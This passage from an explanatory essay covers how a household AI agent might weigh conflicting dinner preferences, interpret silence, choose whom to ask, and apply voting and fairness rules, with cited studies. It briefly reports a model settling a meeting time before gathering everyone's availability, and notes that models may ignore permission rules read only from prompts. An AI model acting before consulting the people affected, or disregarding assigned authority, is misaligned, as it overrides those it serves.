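Averaging the personal shares avoids this, but it lets Chloe's single answer affect the group average as much as Ana's 16. A full hierarchical model is a compromise that weights each person's share roughly in proportion to n / (n + k) when estimating the group average. At *k* = 2, Ana gets 49% of the weight, Ben 33% and Chloe 18%, and the group average is 0.43.

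The best value of *k* depends on how much the members' tastes differ. If they have nearly the same taste, *k* should be large, which brings the weights close to those of pooling. If their tastes vary widely, *k* should be small, so that each person counts almost equally. A company with hundreds of users could estimate this variation from its data. A household of three provides very little evidence, so the value of *k* depends largely on the designer's assumption.

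Borrowing also assumes that Chloe resembles the others until she shows otherwise. This may be reasonable for bedtime or the language spoken at home, but it is risky for anything that sets one member apart, such as an allergy or a religious rule about food.

### Limiting each person's influence

A cap is easier to explain to a household. The agent keeps all of Ana's answers but gives them the weight of no more than a fixed number of answers when it combines them with everyone else's. With a cap of three, Ana's 87.5% preference for spicy has the weight of three answers, Ben's preference has the weight of three and Chloe's has the weight of one, which gives 37.5% for spicy overall. A cap of one gives everyone equal weight, and the result is 29% again.

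Higher caps again give more influence to people who answer more often. The combined share is 49% with a cap of five and 53% with a cap of six, so a seemingly arbitrary choice between the two determines whether it exceeds half. With any cap above one, Chloe still counts less than Ben because she has answered less often.

Liu and colleagues propose a method for documents that groups records by source, removes exact duplicates within each group, and caps how much each group can contribute. The cap also limits how much each wrongly split or merged group can shift the total.

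Removing duplicates makes sense for claims of fact, since a second copy adds no evidence, but for preferences it would discard useful information. Ana's 14 "spicy" and 2 "mild" answers would shrink to one of each, as if she liked both equally. A household agent should therefore keep each person's counts and limit only that person's total weight in the group.

The agent also has to keep track of which answers came from the same person. Suppose two people give two answers each, and two of the four answers favor spicy dishes while the other two favor mild ones. The two people might disagree completely, or each might enjoy both kinds. The number of people and the number of answers are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for documents, showing that two ways of grouping the same records can lead to opposite conclusions even when the number and sizes of the groups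 are the same.

### What silence means

Over 20 weeks, Chloe left 19 questions unanswered. An agent that plans spicy food and treats silence as consent would record 19 votes for spicy food from her. If it did the same for everyone, the household average would be 90% in favor of spicy food, even if the agent estimated each person's preference separately and weighted them equally.

When Chloe doesn't answer, her preference for that week is missing from the agent's data. The last column below shows the possible range of each person's true share over the 20 weeks, depending on what they wanted in the weeks when they didn't answer.

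| | Share among actual answers | Share if silence means "spicy" | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 87.5% | 90% | 70–90% |
| Ben | 0% | 85% | 0–85% |
| Chloe | 0% | 95% | 0–95% |
| Average | 29% | 90% | 23–90% |

Treating silence as consent to spicy food takes the top of every range. Ignoring the silent weeks gives an average near the bottom and assumes that people want the same things whether or not they reply. That is plausible if Chloe is busy, but wrong if she replies only when she dreads another curry, because then her one answer describes an unusual week. If she stopped replying because the agent cooked spicy food after she asked for mild, her silence may be a sign of frustration.

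The agent can't tell from the records alone which explanation is right. It can try contacting Chloe at a different time or through a different channel, or ask her directly how to interpret her silence. Meanwhile, it should report "no answer from Chloe" instead of filling in a preference for her.

She might reply, "If you don't hear from me by five, cook whatever the others want." From then on, her silence counts as consent to that evening's dinner, because she has said so. But it isn't evidence that she likes spicy food, so it shouldn't change the agent's estimate of her tastes.

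Some models act before hearing from everyone. In the meeting-scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B often settled on a time before asking for missing availability. Scheduling was also less successful and took more turns with larger groups.

A standing default causes a slower version of the same problem, since each week without an objection makes it look more like something the household agreed on. Hong and colleagues suggest that smart-home defaults should need periodic reconfirmation and that a setting could show whose comfort it serves. Both design ideas would suit an agent's memory, but the researchers didn't test them.

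### When a frequent answerer should count for more

Giving everyone equal weight is also a choice, and there are reasonable arguments against it. Ana may answer more often because dinner affects her more. If she eats at home six nights a week and Ben and Chloe each eat there two nights, weighting the simple shares by meals eaten gives 53% for spicy.

That argument supports giving Ana more say over the week as a whole, but not necessarily on a night when all three eat together. If she eats alone on four nights, the agent can cook spicy food then without overruling anybody. On the shared nights, each of them has one dinner at stake. An agent that knows who will be home may therefore be able to resolve much of the conflict without weighting their answers unequally.

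Ana may also answer often because she cares more. But how often people answer is a poor measure of how much they care, since it also depends on who has free time, who likes using the agent and whom the agent asks. Asking each person how much they would mind the other dinner would be more direct, though people could exaggerate.

Another argument is that the person who does the work should have more influence over it. If Ana does all the shopping and washing up, the others might accept that her wishes come first. The Taiwanese interviews suggest that an agent couldn't tell who does the work from activity alone. An afternoon of configuration by a father could have a lasting effect on the system, whereas much of the mothers' work was reminding children and checking on them, which a device might never register.

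Some people also answer often because they are looking after others. In one family that Hong and colleagues visited, the father liked the air conditioning at about 22°C. The mother, Samantha, checked the children at bedtime and raised the temperature if they were wrapped tightly in their blankets. An agent that stored each change as her own preference and then capped her influence would give the children's comfort too little weight. The agent should instead record Samantha as the source and the children as the people concerned, as it would for Ben's remark that Ana can't stand coriander. It can then keep a separate estimate for each child, and Samantha's many adjustments make it more certain of what they need.

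If the household wants Ana to count for more, it can set her weight openly. With the simple shares, the average passes one half only if her taste counts about 2.7 times as much as Ben's or Chloe's. The three could discuss whether her share of the housework justifies that. Pooling the answers gives her more than five times Ben's weight and 16 times Chloe's, and those ratios change whenever somebody replies.

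## Whom should the agent ask next?

The agent knows less about Chloe's taste than about the tastes of the other two people in the household, so she is an obvious person to ask. But her answer is useful only if it could lead to a better dinner, and answering takes her time and attention. The value of asking someone is the expected improvement in the decision from their answer, minus the burden of interrupting them.

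### What an answer from Chloe is worth

Suppose all three are eating together tonight. Each gets a benefit of 1 from the dinner they want and 0 from the other, and the agent cooks whichever dinner has the higher expected total benefit. Its earlier Beta estimates put the chance of wanting spicy food at 0.83 for Ana, 0.20 for Ben and 0.33 for Chloe. The expected total is 1.37 for spicy and 1.63 for mild, so the agent would cook mild without asking anyone.

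If it asks Chloe what she wants tonight and she says "mild", the plan stays the same. If she says "spicy", the total for spicy rises to 2.03 and the total for mild falls to 0.97, so switching gains 1.07. The agent expects that answer a third of the time, which makes the question worth about 0.36 before costs. In general, the value of asking person *i* is

(sum over possible answers of: chance of the answer × best total after it) − best total now − cost of asking *i*

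The table uses the same rough cost of 0.15 per answer as the earlier example.

| | Answer that would change the dinner | Chance of that answer | Gain from switching | Value before cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | "Spicy" | 83% | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Ben | "Spicy" | 20% | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Chloe | "Spicy" | 33% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The agent should ask Chloe and then repeat the calculation. Whatever she says, no second question is worth asking, so the agent can start cooking.

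On other nights the agent has no reason to ask Chloe. Suppose Ana has a toothache, and she and Ben have both asked for mild. Mild now wins by at least two to one whatever Chloe wants. An agent that asked questions simply to reduce its uncertainty would still interrupt her unnecessarily, because she is the person it knows least about.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference with one simulated user at a time. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better the agent could act after each answer, and asks the best question only if it expects that to be better than acting immediately. On ambiguous factual questions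 with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated wishes such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of users it had seen no examples of. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. A household agent could announce its plan at noon and ask fewer questions, provided that Chloe would object to a plan she disliked.

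A question about Chloe's lasting taste is worth much less per dinner. If she answers "spicy" and the agent treats that as just one more weekly answer, its estimate for her rises from 0.33 to 0.50. That tips the total only slightly toward spicy, so the question is worth just 0.02 per dinner. The agent needs seven shared dinners to make up for the 0.15 penalty for asking.

If Ben answered "spicy" once, the result would be an exact tie, so the formula gives the question no value, even though a second "spicy" would change the dinner. REVOIR has this weakness because it looks only one step ahead, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise points out that a question can be useful because its answer makes later questions useful.

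These figures also hold only if everyone replies. With the earlier reply rates of 80% for Ana, 15% for Ben and 5% for Chloe, the values before cost fall to 0.02 for Chloe and 0.04 for both Ana and Ben, with Ana slightly ahead. An agent that treated those rates as fixed would go back to asking Ana.

Whom the agent should ask also depends on the decision rule. If the manager in the office example has the final say on the length of the report, asking the engineers whether they want one page or three can't change the outcome. Asking what they need the report for still can, since that question led to the summary with an appendix.

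### Choosing among teachers

Research on whom to ask began as a way to deal with differences in people's care and expertise, rather than in their preferences. Developers train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, and researchers wanted ways to choose among the people who give these judgements, known as teachers.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, used a standard model of an unreliable teacher. If restaurants *i* and *j* have true values Rᵢ and Rⱼ, a teacher with reliability β prefers *i* with probability

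1 / (1 + e^(−β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

The researchers simulated 21 teachers, with β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. A teacher with a β of 0 answers at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the better restaurant. Before each question, the algorithm calculated how large its error would be, on average, after an answer from each teacher. It then asked the teacher whose answer should leave the smallest error.

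Over 100 questions, the algorithm gave more accurate estimates than asking a random teacher or always asking the most reliable one. A less reliable teacher can sometimes be more informative. A perfect teacher always picks the better restaurant, so the answers don't show whether it is slightly or vastly better. If a teacher makes mistakes when two restaurants are close in quality, those mistakes help show how close they are. The algorithm therefore tended to start with reliable teachers and move to less reliable ones later.

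*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for each question and has the agent decide at every step whether to ask or act. In the main test, an agent recommended conferences to a student after consulting three simulated professors, one of whom answered at random, one almost at random and one very accurately. Over 20 versions of the task with 25 runs each, an agent that could choose its professor earned more reward than one whose professors were picked at random. The second agent typically failed to identify the best conference.

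A second experiment replaced the professors with COVID-19 tests of different prices and accuracy. The method identified the best vaccine while using few expensive tests. An algorithm that never paid for a test earned slightly more during the trial, but it didn't learn which vaccine was best.

### When the teachers want different things

Both papers assume the teachers share one underlying preference and differ only in how reliably they report it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and exclude differences in values from the scope of their work. Barnett and colleagues leave to future work the case where people disagree about restaurants because their tastes differ.

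An agent that makes this assumption anyway can go wrong in the household example. Suppose it has to infer each person's reliability from the 20 stored answers, which are mostly "spicy" from Ana and all "mild" from Ben and Chloe. The best-fitting explanation is that the household prefers spicy food, Ana reports this fairly reliably, and Ben and Chloe answer at random. This explanation fits the answers about ten times as well as the best one in which the household prefers mild food.

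The agent has then mistaken Ben's and Chloe's tastes for noise. Random answers contain no information, so it has no reason to ask either person again and is unlikely to discover its mistake. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of reliability could similarly lead a system to ask some groups too rarely.

Several later papers drop the assumption of a shared preference. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) considers users who split 51% to 49% between two answers. A system that can't tell the users apart must either always disappoint the 49% or disappoint everyone about half the time. The paper proposes learning features that many people's preferences have in common, then estimating how much each one matters to a particular user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) takes a similar approach and selects questions that reveal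 a user's preferences efficiently. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method that can adapt to a new user after a few questions, even though its training data doesn't identify who gave which answer.

These methods help an agent decide what to ask Chloe, but not whether to ask her or Ben. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the question and the teacher together, but it estimates a single set of preferences for everyone. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, most methods in this area still model teachers as differing in how rational they are.

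*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is an exception. It discusses how to choose annotators when people can reasonably label the same item differently. A system might seek out someone from a minority, or choose annotators who together represent the range of views. This is closer to the household's problem, but the goal is a good set of labels, whereas the people in a household have to live with what the agent decides.

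Research on voting fits better, since voters want different things and an election has one outcome. In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) studied how to collect votes through a series of questions, each chosen based on the answers so far. They found that for most common voting rules, a computer can easily check whether those answers already settle the result, but that choosing the questions efficiently is computationally hard for all of them except plurality, in which each voter names one favourite. With three people and two dinners, an agent can check every possibility.

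Lu and Boutilier's *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* presents a method that chooses questions by considering the worst case. For each option, the method calculates how much better another option could turn out to be, depending on the answers still missing. It favours the option with the smallest figure and asks questions that reduce that figure. If Ana has said "spicy" tonight and Ben "mild", either dinner could turn out to be one vote worse than the other, so the agent needs Chloe's answer. If both have said "mild", the figure for mild is zero and the agent can stop. The method doesn't need estimates of how likely Chloe is to want spicy food, but it may ask about very unlikely possibilities.

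### Finding the colleague who knows

In a workplace, an agent may not know who has the information it needs. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark for this problem. It simulates organisations of 2 to 20 people, each of whom has different documents. One person gives the agent a task, and the agent searches short, sometimes misleading descriptions of what the others know, decides whom to message, and combines their replies.

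The main test has 500 questions about tables of data. Some are harder because a table is split between two people, one colleague refers the agent to another, or the necessary information has been removed. A language model scored each response as 0, 50 or 100.

| Model | Average score | People contacted per task | Contacted people who were needed | Needed people who were contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
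| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.8 | 1.5 | 61% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 1.2 | 60% | 83% |
| Phi-3-medium | 24.4 | 1.0 | 23% | 52% |

GPT-4 Turbo contacted about as many people as an ideal agent would have (1.5 per task), but often the wrong ones. When a colleague had to refer it to someone else, its average score fell to 38.0. In a sample of 40 imperfect responses, half of the failures involved not contacting everyone relevant. Another quarter came from badly worded or overly specific questions, which led colleagues to conclude they had nothing useful.

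Sending everyone the user's original question once lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score to 34.6 and raised the number of messages per task from 9.0 to 11.4. In a second test, where the agent had to write summaries from documents held by different people, GPT-4 Turbo almost always contacted people who had relevant material. A common failure was not asking a follow-up question when someone had more than one useful document.

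Most of the colleagues were simulated, but human participants played one colleague in each of 100 tasks. The average score was 50, compared with 44 when every colleague was simulated, and people asked the agent to clarify its questions more often than simulated colleagues did. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

The colleagues in PeopleJoin are informants, not principals, so once the agent has the right table, it doesn't matter who supplied it, and messaging anyone else wastes their time. As with the organiser in Muses-Bench, one well-informed person can stand in for several on questions of fact, but not on what each of them wants. An agent that is good at finding the colleague who knows the answer could still fail to ask everyone with a stake.

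### In private or in front of the others

People may answer the same question differently depending on who is listening. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people heard several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. A family choosing dinner is a very different setting, and PeopleJoin can't show whether the effect applies there because its agents use only one-to-one chats.

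Suppose Ana has already written "spicy" in the family's group chat. Spicy now leads by 1.53 to 1.47, and a private answer from Chloe is worth 0.40 before any deduction for asking her, because she may well say "mild" and change the dinner. If the agent asks her in the group chat instead, she might write "spicy" to avoid a fuss. If she does that a third of the time when she wants mild, the question is worth only 0.27, because the agent misses a third of her objections. It may also store a preference she doesn't have.

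Asking in private avoids this and lets people give reasons they wouldn't share with the group. But in a group discussion, Ana may change her mind if she learns that chilli gives Ben heartburn, and everyone can see what the agent based its choice on. The agent could get some of the benefits of both by collecting answers privately and then showing everyone its plan, along with only the answers and reasons people have agreed to share.

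The agent can also contact people one at a time or all at once. Suppose the household wants the agent to be certain what the majority wants tonight. If it asks Ben and Chloe first and turns to Ana only when they disagree, it needs 2.4 answers on average instead of three, assuming their wishes are independent. But it has to wait for Ben's and Chloe's answers before it knows whether to ask Ana, which could make dinner late.

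The wording of the question can also affect the answer. "Ana would like spicy. Is that all right?" reveals Ana's answer and makes agreeing easier than objecting. "Spicy or mild tonight?" doesn't favour either answer. A default based on Chloe's own record, such as "Mild again?", at least doesn't push her towards someone else's taste, but it can keep an outdated preference in place.

### Sharing out the questions

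A question's burden depends on whom the agent asks and when. REVOIR's penalty for factual questions depends on the number of words the agent and user write, and short messages have no penalty. This accounts for the effort of reading and writing, but not the annoyance of an interruption. Jhamtani and colleagues warn that too many requests from AI agents could overwhelm people at work, but their benchmark doesn't account for how busy a colleague is. If messaging Chloe during a meeting has a penalty of 0.50, her answer isn't worth the interruption, but the same question may be worth asking an hour later.

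An and colleagues suggest letting users limit how much the assistant asks, postpone questions and mark times when it shouldn't interrupt. They also suggest that the assistant choose questions based on what it doesn't know. If it doesn't know what Chloe generally likes, it could ask about her usual taste. If it knows her usual taste but not whether tonight is an exception, it could ask about tonight.

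In a group, the agent needs a separate limit on how many questions it asks each person. The most valuable person to ask will often be the one whose taste the agent knows least about, so an agent that considers only the household's total benefit could keep asking Chloe, who may have the least patience for questions. If it were limited to asking her one question a week, it would ask when her answer matters most. On other nights it could ask Ben, whose answer is worth 0.27 in the first example, or cook mild food without asking. It should also check with Ana now and then, because it could otherwise rely on her old answers long after her taste has changed.

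## How should the agent decide when the conflict is real?

Suppose the agent knows who said what and has ruled out misunderstandings, but Ana, Ben and Chloe still want different dinners from one pot. It has asked each of them to rate three dishes, where a higher number means a better dinner. The curry is spicy and the other two are mild.

| Dinner | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest rating | Ratings multiplied |
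|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 40 |
| Pasta | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 72 |
| Soup | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 80 |

A majority vote selects pasta, the favourite of both Ben and Chloe. Choosing the dish with the highest total rating selects curry. A rule that protects the worst-off person selects soup, because nobody rates it below 4. Even if all nine ratings are accurate, another question about food won't settle which dinner to cook, because the household still needs a decision rule.

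### Giving one person the decision

Under an authority rule, one person decides. The usual defence is that this person answers for the result. If the manager in the office example has to defend the report to the client, the manager has a good claim to decide its length. An owner has a similar claim, since few people would let a vote decide who may borrow Ana's car.

The main objection is that authority over one matter tends to spread to others. Paying for the kitchen speaker doesn't entitle someone to choose everyone's dinner, but in the smart-home interviews described earlier, whoever set up the devices often ended up controlling them. A defender can reply that the agent should record what each person has authority over and who granted it. Nobody in this household has authority over the shared dinner, so they need another rule unless they agree that the cook chooses.

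### Majority, total and worst-off

Majority voting has a strong defence when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one person's change of mind break a tie. With three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but here pasta beats both curry and soup by two votes to one.

The objection to voting is that it ignores how much people care. Chloe prefers pasta to curry by 2 points and Ana prefers curry to pasta by 8, but their votes count the same. The same person can also lose every time. A defender might answer that equal votes are easy to check and don't require anyone to measure feelings. That is a good answer for a single dinner, but a weaker one if Ana loses every week.

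John Harsanyi defended totals in the 1950s by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which member of the group they will be. With an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chloe, that person can expect a rating of 5 from curry, 4.7 from pasta and 4.3 from soup. The objection is that Ana's pleasure doesn't make Ben's dinner any better. Supporters of totals can reply that Ben will have strong feelings about other decisions and will win those. That reply works only if strong feelings are spread fairly evenly across the household.

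John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own position, but he thought they would guard against the worst one. He meant this argument for the basic institutions of a society, and it can look extreme when applied to a choice of dinner. If soup were worth only 3 to each person, the worst-off rule would still select it over pasta, lowering the total from 14 to 9 so that Ana could gain 1 point.

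A milder version sets a minimum rating. The agent removes any dinner that someone rates below, say, 2, and then picks the one with the highest total from the rest. This rules out curry, which Ben rated 1, and selects pasta. The choice of minimum matters, though, since a minimum of 3 would leave only soup.

### Comparing one person's rating with another's

If the agent only asks people "spicy or mild?", it can count votes, but it can't add up their ratings of each dish. Ana's answer of "spicy" could mean that she rates curry 10 and pasta 2, or curry 6 and pasta 5.

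Ratings provide more information, but people may use the scale differently. If Ana exaggerates and her ratings should be halved, the totals become 10 for curry, 13 for pasta and 11 for soup, so pasta wins. The worst-off rule has the same weakness. If Ana is reserved and her ratings should be doubled, pasta and soup tie with a lowest rating of 4, and pasta wins on the next-lowest rating.

More careful questions don't solve this problem. The agent could offer Ana a choice between soup for certain and a gamble between curry and pasta. Her ratings imply that she would take the gamble if the chance of curry were above 25%. The same kind of question would show where soup falls between Ben's best and worst dinners, and between Chloe's. But the agent can't tell from any of these answers whether the gap between best and worst matters more to Ana than to Ben.

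One common fix is to rescale each person's ratings so that their worst dinner scores 0 and their best scores 1. The totals are then 1 for curry, 2 for pasta and 1.35 for soup. This stops anyone from gaining influence by using large numbers, but it assumes that the choice matters equally to everyone, even though Chloe's original ratings differ by only 2 points. Using the original ratings assumes that a point means the same to all three people. The designer has to pick one of these assumptions, just as someone had to choose the weights in the first section.

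Multiplying the ratings avoids part of the difficulty. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah explain in *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) that John Nash proposed this as a solution to bargaining problems. If Ana's ratings all double, all three products double too, so soup still wins. The product also falls sharply when anyone's rating is close to zero, which protects Ben from the curry.

The result does depend on what zero means. If all Ana's ratings were 10 points higher, the products would be 80 for curry, 432 for pasta and 280 for soup, and pasta would win. In bargaining theory, zero usually stands for what people get if they fail to agree, so the agent would have to know how each person feels about the alternative to a shared dinner, such as making their own sandwich.

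For a household, rough categories may be more useful than finer numerical scores. "I'd enjoy it", "I'd eat it" and "I'd skip dinner" describe what would happen, so they are easier to compare between people than a 4 and a 6. The categories won't settle close cases, such as when curry leads pasta by one point.

### Compromise and separate dinners

Soup was a compromise already on the list. An agent can also propose a new compromise, but an option halfway between two others may suit nobody. The two-page report, for example, was too long for the manager and too short for the engineers. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, models' blended answers also often leaned towards one side. The agent should therefore ask people to rate its proposal before treating it as fair.

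Cooking two pots gives everyone their favourite, with ratings of 10, 6 and 6. The total is 22, which is 7 more than for curry alone. Under the highest-total rule, a second pot is worthwhile if the extra work lowers the total by less than 7 points. But the burden may fall on one person. If Ana has to cook her own curry every week while Ben and Chloe eat together, she gets her favourite dish but has more work and misses their company. The household can share the work, or keep separate dinners for nights when somebody would otherwise get a very bad one.

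### Taking turns

The dinner happens every week, so the agent can consider how well each person fares over time. The table adds up the ratings over three weeks.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta every week (majority) | 6 | 18 | 18 | 42 |
| Curry every week (highest total) | 30 | 3 | 12 | 45 |
| Soup every week (worst-off) | 12 | 12 | 15 | 39 |
| Each person chooses once | 14 | 13 | 16 | 43 |

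When each person chooses once, the household has curry in Ana's week and pasta in the other two, and all three people do better than they would with soup every week. A cautious agent that protects the worst-off person one evening at a time can therefore leave everyone worse off over three weeks. If it applies the same rule to the three-week totals, it selects one curry and two pastas, as taking turns does. Choosing the menu with the highest product of the three people's totals gives the same result.

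Compromising can be better than taking turns. Conitzer and colleagues describe two people with two decisions to make. In each decision, one option gives 1 to one person and nothing to the other, while a compromise gives each of them two-thirds. Compromising twice gives each person 1⅓ in total, compared with 1 from taking turns. In the dinner example, always choosing soup would be better than taking turns if everyone liked soup one point more, because three weeks of it would then give 15, 15 and 18.

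Conitzer and colleagues judge such plans against each person's proportional share, which for three people is a third of what each would get by making every decision alone. Over three weeks, Ana's share is 10 and Ben's and Chloe's are 6 each. Majority voting gives Ana only 6, while taking turns gives everyone more than their share.

No method can guarantee proportional shares in every case, since a single dinner may have only one winner. The paper therefore proposes weaker guarantees. One is that each person would reach their proportional share if a single decision changed in their favour. This is quite lenient over short periods. Pasta every week meets it for the first six weeks, even though Ana never gets her choice. Another is that each person gets at least their round robin share, which is what they would get from choosing last in each round if the decisions they don't control were worth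 nothing to them. Ana's round robin share is 10 over three weeks, and pasta every week gives her less than that.

The researchers compared three methods. Taking turns provides both guarantees but can miss a plan that is better for everyone. Maximising the product of the totals never misses such a plan and provides the one-decision guarantee, but it guarantees only a fraction of the round robin share, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows. Protecting the worst-off person, after rescaling everyone's utilities, provides the full round robin share but only half of the one-decision guarantee. The last two methods can take very long to compute for large problems, though not for three people and a few dinners.

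In Conitzer and colleagues' version of taking turns, people choose which decision to control as well as its outcome. This helps when some decisions matter more to them than others. If Ben minds spicy food only before an early shift, he can use his turn on one of those nights. People can also trade across different kinds of decision. In the paper's opening example, one person accepts the other's favourite food in return for choosing the film.

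All this assumes that the decisions are known in advance and that utilities add up. But a household doesn't know who will be home in three weeks, and a third pasta in a row may be less welcome than the first. The model also doesn't allow negative utilities, so it is a poor fit for a dinner that gives Ben heartburn. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) proposes a related guarantee that allows for outcomes people dislike, and shows that a variant of taking turns always provides it.

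### Carrying losses forward

An agent that doesn't know what future decisions will involve can still use the results of past ones. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) gives the example of five friends who eat out together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a majority vote sends them to a French restaurant every time. Lackner argues that they should eat Indian food 40% of the time. His methods take past results into account, even when the options change between decisions.

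People don't give ratings under these methods. Each person approves one or more options, and most of the methods adjust how much that person's vote counts. The one that Lackner calls Perpetual Consensus works as follows:

1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. The option with the most weight behind it wins, ignoring anyone whose weight is zero or less.
3. Everyone's weight rises by 1.
4. The people who got their way share a cost equal to the size of the group.

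Suppose Ana approves only curry, while Ben and Chloe approve only pasta.

| Week | Weight for curry (Ana) | Weight for pasta (Ben + Chloe) | Dinner | New weights: Ana, Ben, Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Pasta | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Curry | 0, 1.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | Pasta | 1, 1, 1 |

In week one, Ben and Chloe win and split a deduction of 3, so each of their weights gains 1 and loses 1.5. Ana wins alone in week two and takes the full deduction. After three weeks the weights are back where they started and the cycle repeats. Ana has got her choice at one dinner in three, the same as if they had taken turns, but nobody had to set up a rota. The method would also adapt if Chloe started to prefer curry.

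Lackner checks eight rules, including ordinary approval voting, for three properties. A rule should be proportional when tastes stay the same, a unanimous decision shouldn't affect later ones, and there should be a limit on how many times in a row a person can lose. Only Perpetual Consensus has all three. With three people, his limit means nobody loses five times in a row.

A simpler rule, Perpetual Reset, adds 1 to the weight of everyone who loses and resets every winner's weight to 1. With three people, it guarantees that nobody loses four times in a row, but it fails the second property. Suppose Ana has built up a weight of 3, and the household then has pancakes, which they all love. Everyone's weight returns to 1, so Ana loses her extra weight because of a dinner that nobody disputed.

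Another rule, Perpetual Quota, gives each person a quota of wins based on how many people share their taste. The further someone is below their quota, the more their vote counts. No one shares Ana's taste in dinners, so her quota grows by a third each week. Ben and Chloe share a taste, so their quotas each grow by two-thirds. In 10,000 simulated series of 20 decisions, with one group of 14 people and another of 6, this rule was among the best both at giving people their fair number of wins and at spreading influence evenly. Ordinary approval voting did poorly on both measures. Lackner recommends Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, although Perpetual Quota doesn't limit how many times in a row someone can lose.

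*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) pursues the same idea, defining rules under which a group with a given percentage of the voters can control the same percentage of decisions. *Perpetual Voting* (2021), which came after Lackner's paper and has the same main title, adds a practical reason for such rules: people who keep losing may stop taking part.

Approvals don't record how much each person likes a dish. In the dinner example, if all three people also tick soup as acceptable, Perpetual Consensus selects it every week. Their ratings then total 12, 12 and 15 over three weeks, which is worse for each of them than taking turns. The agent should explain whether approving a dish means "I'd be happy with this" or only "I could eat it".

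### What the agent has to remember

The agent needs to keep only one number per person from week to week to run Perpetual Consensus. It should also keep a record of each decision so that it can correct mistakes and answer questions. The record should include the options, who took part, what each person approved, the outcome, and the weights before and after.

Attribution errors can then change later decisions. If the agent records Ana's loss under Ben's name, Ben's vote counts for more next week instead of hers. With a full record, the agent can correct the name and recalculate.

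The household also has to decide which losses count. Ana may think losing the vote on dinner should give her more say over the film, while Ben may want to keep the two decisions separate. The household needs a rule for people who are away, too. If Chloe eats elsewhere on pasta night, she hasn't really won, but she may not have lost either. Lackner leaves open how to treat absent people and newcomers, but notes that they should be treated fairly without gaining from staying away.

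*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies automated delegates that vote on behalf of people who don't take part. A delegate for Chloe would have to predict her vote from very little evidence, and her weight would then drop for winning dinners she may not have wanted. A household agent could instead freeze her weight until she returns, although that also freezes any claim she has built up. These methods can also tempt people to hide what they want, which the next section covers.

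### Enforcing ranks in software

Some researchers have built systems that apply a decision rule outside the language model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) argue in *Harness-MU* that ordinary software should enforce who has permission and whose instructions come first, because a model that only reads such rules in its prompt may not follow them.

Harness-MU has four parts. Before the model writes anything, a program called the gatekeeper records what each person may see. A language-model mediator then receives each person's authority level, which it may not change, and plans how to treat each request. Separate copies of the model write a reply to each user without seeing the other users' conversations. A checking program then blocks replies that contain protected text and sends back those that miss a stated requirement.

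When requests conflict, the mediator follows the highest-ranked person and keeps whatever else is compatible. In an example from its instructions, a user with authority level 10 wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely", a user at level 4 wants "Best regards", and another user at level 4 wants at least three bullet points. The mediator would end the text with "Yours sincerely" and include the bullet points.

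Fan and colleagues compared the system with Muses-Bench's standard agent on the benchmark's instruction and privacy scenarios. The table shows the results for 368 conflicts. The first two columns of figures count only the requirements of the highest-ranked users.

| Model | Top-ranked users, standard agent | Top-ranked users, Harness-MU | Per-user average, standard agent | Per-user average, Harness-MU |
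|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.0% | 97.4% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85.1% | 95.8% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 92.3% | 11.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 30.9% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 14.0% |

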